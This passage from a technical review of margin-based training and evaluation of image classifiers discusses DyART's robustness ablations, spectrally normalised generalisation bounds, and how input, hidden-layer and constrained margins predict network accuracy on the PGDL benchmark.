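With their settings of $\alpha = 3$ and $\gamma = 16/255$, the exponential does little to prioritize images near the boundary. It gives an image on the boundary a weight of 1 and an image just below the cutoff a weight of 0.83. Most of the prioritization comes from the cutoff, which excludes images farther away.

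DyART measures the distance with FAB, the search by Croce and Hein. To avoid computing a gradient for every class, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rival logits, $\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\beta f_j}$. The combination is never lower than the highest rival logit, so the soft boundary it defines is never farther than the real one. With ten classes and $\beta = 5$, it is at most 0.44 higher than that logit.

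Including every competing class may matter because Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increases the number of different classes near an image. Moving only the runner-up class's boundary farther away could leave another class's boundary close.

DyART also uses a closed-form expression for the gradient of the margin, instead of the approximations used by Elsayed and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues. It begins with ordinary training, because the margin loss applies only to correctly classified images.

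### Which components help

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added parts of DyART to the input-only version of the loss by Elsayed and colleagues. They trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. For each method, the table lists the run with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, an improved form of projected gradient descent that raises the cross-entropy loss. All results are percentages.

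| Training | Unchanged images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order margin loss | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.2 | 26.8 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| With distances from FAB | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
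| With distances from FAB and the soft boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and using the exponential loss both help, while using more precise distances does not. But these conclusions are based on the APGD-CE attack, and the stronger AutoAttack broke every network except DyART almost completely. The exponential loss with weight 1,000 looks more robust than DyART under APGD-CE but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

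Inflated logits could explain the 49-point difference, since the simpler losses widen the logit gap but assume a fixed slope. Repeating APGD-CE with the logits divided by a large constant would test this.

Even the APGD-CE results do not separate the effect of the exponential shape from the effect of the weight on the margin loss. The exponential loss gave no improvement at weight 25, and Brooks and colleagues did not try the original loss at weight 1,000. The largest weight they tried with the original loss was 25, which was also the best.

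They attribute DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradient. That is plausible, but no run adds only the gradient, and DyART combines it with all the other components. The gradient is also not sufficient for robustness, since another DyART run, which they selected for its accuracy on unchanged images, reached 84.9 percent on those images and 0.01 percent under AutoAttack. They left out weight averaging and the ten million generated images that Xu and colleagues used, so DyART can do better than 33.2 percent.

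### Matching the method to the goal

The right margin to enlarge depends on which changes the network will face. Zhang and colleagues point out that their certificates for detecting manipulated inputs become stronger when training enlarges the input-space margins of unaltered inputs.

Logit thresholds need to be rechecked after training for larger input margins, because the rankings of examples by logit margin and by input margin agreed unusually weakly in the networks from Ding and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues. In networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however, a larger logit margin guarantees a larger minimum distance to the decision boundary, because the network's slope is limited.

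| Goal | Margin to train for | Cost | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary or mildly corrupted images | Logit margin, with a consistency term | About twice the training time | Accuracy on corruptions absent from training, and the size of the logits |
| Accuracy with few examples or wrong labels | Margins at several layers | 20 to 60% more training time | Accuracy on clean test data, and the spread of activations |
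| Some robustness without adversarial examples | First-order input margin, through a slope penalty | One extra gradient per class, or one in total with the shortcut | Accuracy under AutoAttack, since weaker attacks may overstate the gain |
| Robustness at one known perturbation size | Adversarial training at that size, with an optional slope penalty | An attack on every batch | Accuracy under AutoAttack at that size, and the share of margins near zero |
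| Robustness when the perturbation size is unknown | Input margin up to a cap | A boundary search for each correctly classified image | Input margins, accuracy under AutoAttack at several sizes, and rank agreement with the logit margin |
| A guaranteed distance | Logit margin in a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 | A restricted architecture and usually some accuracy | Certified accuracy, and accuracy under attack at the same radius |

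## Comparing whole models by their margins

Networks can be ranked by their average margin over many images, but the ranking may depend on the space in which the margins are measured. Most of the evidence on this comes from attempts to predict accuracy on new images. The usual target is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A measure that predicted this gap from the training data alone would help people choose between networks when they have too few labelled images for a separate test set.

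### Why generalisation bounds divide the output margin

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an upper limit on test error that depends on the logit margins of the training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every network and every threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

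The first term, $\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$, is the share of training examples whose true class leads by at most $\gamma$. In the second, $\lVert X\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, $W$ is the width of the widest layer, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The spectral complexity $R$ measures the size of the weights. For a ReLU network, it is the product of the layers' spectral norms and a correction factor. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the second term but can increase the first.

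Scaling up the logits increases the margin and $R$ by the same factor, so dividing the margin by $R$ prevents this scaling from shrinking the bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason a valid bound needs the division. The product of spectral norms is also a loose Lipschitz constant, so dividing by it brings the logit margin closer to a distance in input space.

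Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, which give a network nothing useful to learn. The raw logit margins of the two networks had similar distributions. The random-label margins were clearly smaller only after both sets were divided by spectral complexity and the scale of the data. The average logit margin alone can therefore fail to show whether a network has learned anything useful.

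Normalised output margins can also distinguish less extreme cases. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) describes 100 convolutional networks that started training from random weights of different sizes. Those with larger normalised margins tended to have lower test error. But Mouton notes that such measures predicted generalisation poorly in a much broader 2019 comparison by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues. Mouton also notes that bounds of this kind are usually too loose to give useful estimates of test error.

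Khazem cites the bound as a reason to penalise logit margins below 1 in training. The penalty reduces the bound's first term, but the bound as a whole improves only if the spectral complexity doesn't grow enough to cancel that reduction.

### Predicting the gap from hidden layers

Jiang and colleagues predicted the generalisation gap from margins at the input and three hidden layers. Their method works as follows.

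1. Compute the first-order estimate of the margin at each of the four layers for every correctly classified training image, and divide it by the spread of the layer's activations.
2. Summarise each layer's margins with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit beyond which margins count as outliers.
3. Take the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the gap from these logarithms, using networks whose test accuracy is known.

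The table gives the $R^2$ of the regression's predictions for networks left out of the fitting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the gap that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average gap.

| Margins used | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
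| Output, divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | Not computed | Not computed |
| Input | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Earliest hidden layer used | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Middle hidden layer used | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Latest hidden layer used | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Input and all three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Combining the layers worked best in every group, and no single layer was reliably good. On CIFAR-100, input margins did better than margins at two of the hidden layers.

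These results do not establish that larger margins go with smaller gaps. In the regression for the convolutional networks, a larger median margin at the input lowers the predicted gap, but a larger upper quartile raises it, so the regression can use the shape of the distribution as well as its average. Predicting the gaps was also easier than choosing between similar networks, because the gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points in the first group and from 1 to 75 in the last.

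### Mouton's test on eight groups of networks

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) benchmark, from a 2020 competition, is a harder test. It contains 550 small convolutional networks in eight groups, called tasks. The networks in a task share a training dataset but differ in settings such as depth, width, batch size and weight decay. Every network reached about 99 percent accuracy or more on its training data, so ranking networks by their generalization gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

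Mouton first repeated the regression. On one task, it used 20 summary numbers but was fitted to only 21 networks, and its average $R^2$ on the remaining networks was −2,215. When the regression used only two numbers per layer, hidden-layer margins gave an $R^2$ between 0.63 and 0.93 on six tasks, but only 0.30 and 0.38 on the other two.

A simpler approach is to rank the networks by their average margin, which requires no fitting and no known test accuracies. The table gives the Kendall correlation between this ranking and the ranking by test accuracy. The constrained margins in the last column are a later variant of the input margin, described below.

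| Training data | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
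| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

On average, comparing input margins orders about 62 percent of pairs of networks correctly, while comparing margins in the first hidden layer orders about 75 percent correctly.

Average margins in different spaces can rank the same networks very differently. In the first CIFAR-10 task, average margins at the last hidden layer order about 91 percent of network pairs correctly, while those at the input order about 51 percent correctly. The two rankings therefore disagree on at least about 40 percent of the pairs.

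Choosing the layer is a serious practical problem, and Mouton found no way to tell in advance which one would work. The first hidden layer is best on average, but the last is much better on the first CIFAR-10 task and almost useless on both CINIC-10 tasks. Averaging over all the layers gives 0.42.

Mouton also could not trace the failures to a particular training setting. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, margins at the first hidden layer ranked every pair correctly on Oxford Flowers but did no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the difficulty may be that some networks are almost equally accurate, since test accuracy ranges only from 90.4 to 93.6 percent on Fashion-MNIST and from 44.8 to 51.8 percent on Oxford Pets.

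A high correlation can also be misleading. If greater depth increases both margins and accuracy, the two will correlate even if margins carry no other information about accuracy. The competition therefore used a score called conditional mutual information. It compares networks that share two training settings and measures how much information the order of their margins gives about the order of their accuracies. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the lowest over all pairs of settings. On SVHN, margins at the input and at the first hidden layer have nearly equal Kendall correlations, but the input margin scores 6 and the hidden-layer margin 37. Much of the input margin's correlation there may come from the training settings.

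### More exact distances barely help

The first-order estimate can be far from the true distance, so measurement error might explain the poor rankings. To test this, Mouton remeasured the margins of up to 5,000 training images per network with the modified DeepFool search.

| Method | Average correlation, input | Average correlation, first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.24 | 0.51 |
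| Modified DeepFool, full steps | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Modified DeepFool, quarter steps | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Quarter steps generally find closer boundary points, yet they gave the lowest correlation for input margins. The largest improvement from DeepFool on any task was about 0.10. Measurement error is therefore not the main reason input margins fail to predict accuracy.

This result is about averages, in which errors on individual images can partly cancel, so it gives no reason to trust the first-order estimate for a single image.

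### Constrained input margins

The nearest boundary point may be in a direction that matters little for recognising new images. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the edge of the image are always black. A network's response to changes in these pixels affects its input margins but not its accuracy on ordinary digits.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, therefore search for the boundary only along the main directions in which the training images vary. They find these directions with principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If $P$ is the matrix whose rows are the first few directions, the first-order estimate of the constrained margin for classes $i$ and $j$ is

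$$\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert P\,(\nabla_x f_i(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x))\rVert_2} .$$

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the training data vary almost entirely along the first. Linear classifiers A and B both have a logit gap of 2 at some input. The gap's gradient is (1, 10) in A and (4, 1) in B.

| Classifier | Input margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 |

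Classifier B has the larger input margin, but A has the larger constrained margin because A is sensitive mostly to the second coordinate, which the search excludes. A constrained margin is never smaller than the true input margin, since it is the shortest distance over fewer directions.

For the benchmark, Mouton and colleagues used only three to eight directions per dataset, though most of the datasets have 3,072, and measured the distances with a modified DeepFool. This took one or two minutes per network. The average correlation was 0.66, and constrained margins did better than margins at the first hidden layer on every task except the two with CINIC-10. More exact distances did help here, as the first-order version averaged only 0.58.

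Mouton and colleagues developed the method on four of the tasks and kept the other four for testing. On the test tasks, constrained margins averaged a conditional mutual information score of 27.3, against 24.2 for the best earlier method in their comparison and 6.5 for a normalised output margin.

When ten directions were used at a time on two of the tasks, the correlation fell as the variance of the directions decreased, and eventually became negative. The thesis also examines the perturbations that an unrestricted search finds. The directions that account for 70 percent of the variance in the images contributed only about 1 percent of the total perturbation, while those that account for the last 1 percent of the variance usually contributed 40 to 80 percent. These shares are calculated from summed absolute changes, which give many tiny changes more weight than squared lengths would.

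Directions with large variance are not always useful. If two classes differ by 2 in one coordinate and the others contain only noise with a standard deviation of 10, the search would follow the noisy coordinates and miss the nearby boundary. Constrained margins are also less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the relationship between constrained margin and accuracy differs between networks with two and six convolutional layers, so the same margin can correspond to different accuracies.

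It is still unclear why margins in hidden layers predict accuracy better than margins in the input space. Mouton suggests that hidden layers may suppress irrelevant directions, so that distances in those layers reflect differences that matter for recognition. The success of constrained margins fits this explanation but does not test it.

### Other tasks and larger models

Two papers test whether margins predict how well image-splicing detectors, which look for regions pasted in from other pictures, perform on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing* (2024) applies a version of Jiang and colleagues' method to 138 detectors and measures their gaps on 20 other image domains. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) examines each layer separately and reports that margins correlate clearly with the gap at the first and last hidden layers,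 but not at the layers in between.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) covers much larger pretrained models, with vision models tested on ImageNet and language models on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models whose final-layer representations varied in fewer dimensions tended to be more accurate, but the study did not measure margins. The benchmark networks have at most 12 convolutional layers, so the correlations found in them may not hold for large pretrained models.

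### A predictor of accuracy is not a measure of robustness

Hidden-layer margins predict accuracy better than input margins do, but this doesn't make them a better measure of robustness, because robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary in input space.

Accuracy and robustness can rank networks in opposite orders. In the pair of networks that Paiton and colleagues compared, adversarial training lowered accuracy but moved the boundary farther from the typical image, so a measure that perfectly predicted accuracy would rank the more fragile network higher. Among normally trained networks, the relationship varies. Mouton cites Su and colleagues, who found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet networks were less robust, and Rozsa and colleagues, who found the opposite among eight networks. In the benchmark results, input margins correlate positively with accuracy on some tasks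 and slightly negatively on others.

Constrained margins are distances in input space, but they have the same limitation because an attacker can perturb the input in any direction. In the example above, classifier A has a constrained margin of 2, but an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.2.

A network with a higher average input margin can still be less robust to perturbations of a given size. Suppose one network has margins of 0.1 and 3 on two images, and another has a margin of 1 on both. The first network has the higher average, 1.55, but a perturbation of size 0.5 can change its decision on the first image and can't change either of the second network's decisions. A better measure of robustness is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with an input margin above the relevant perturbation size, using the same norm and input scale for every network.
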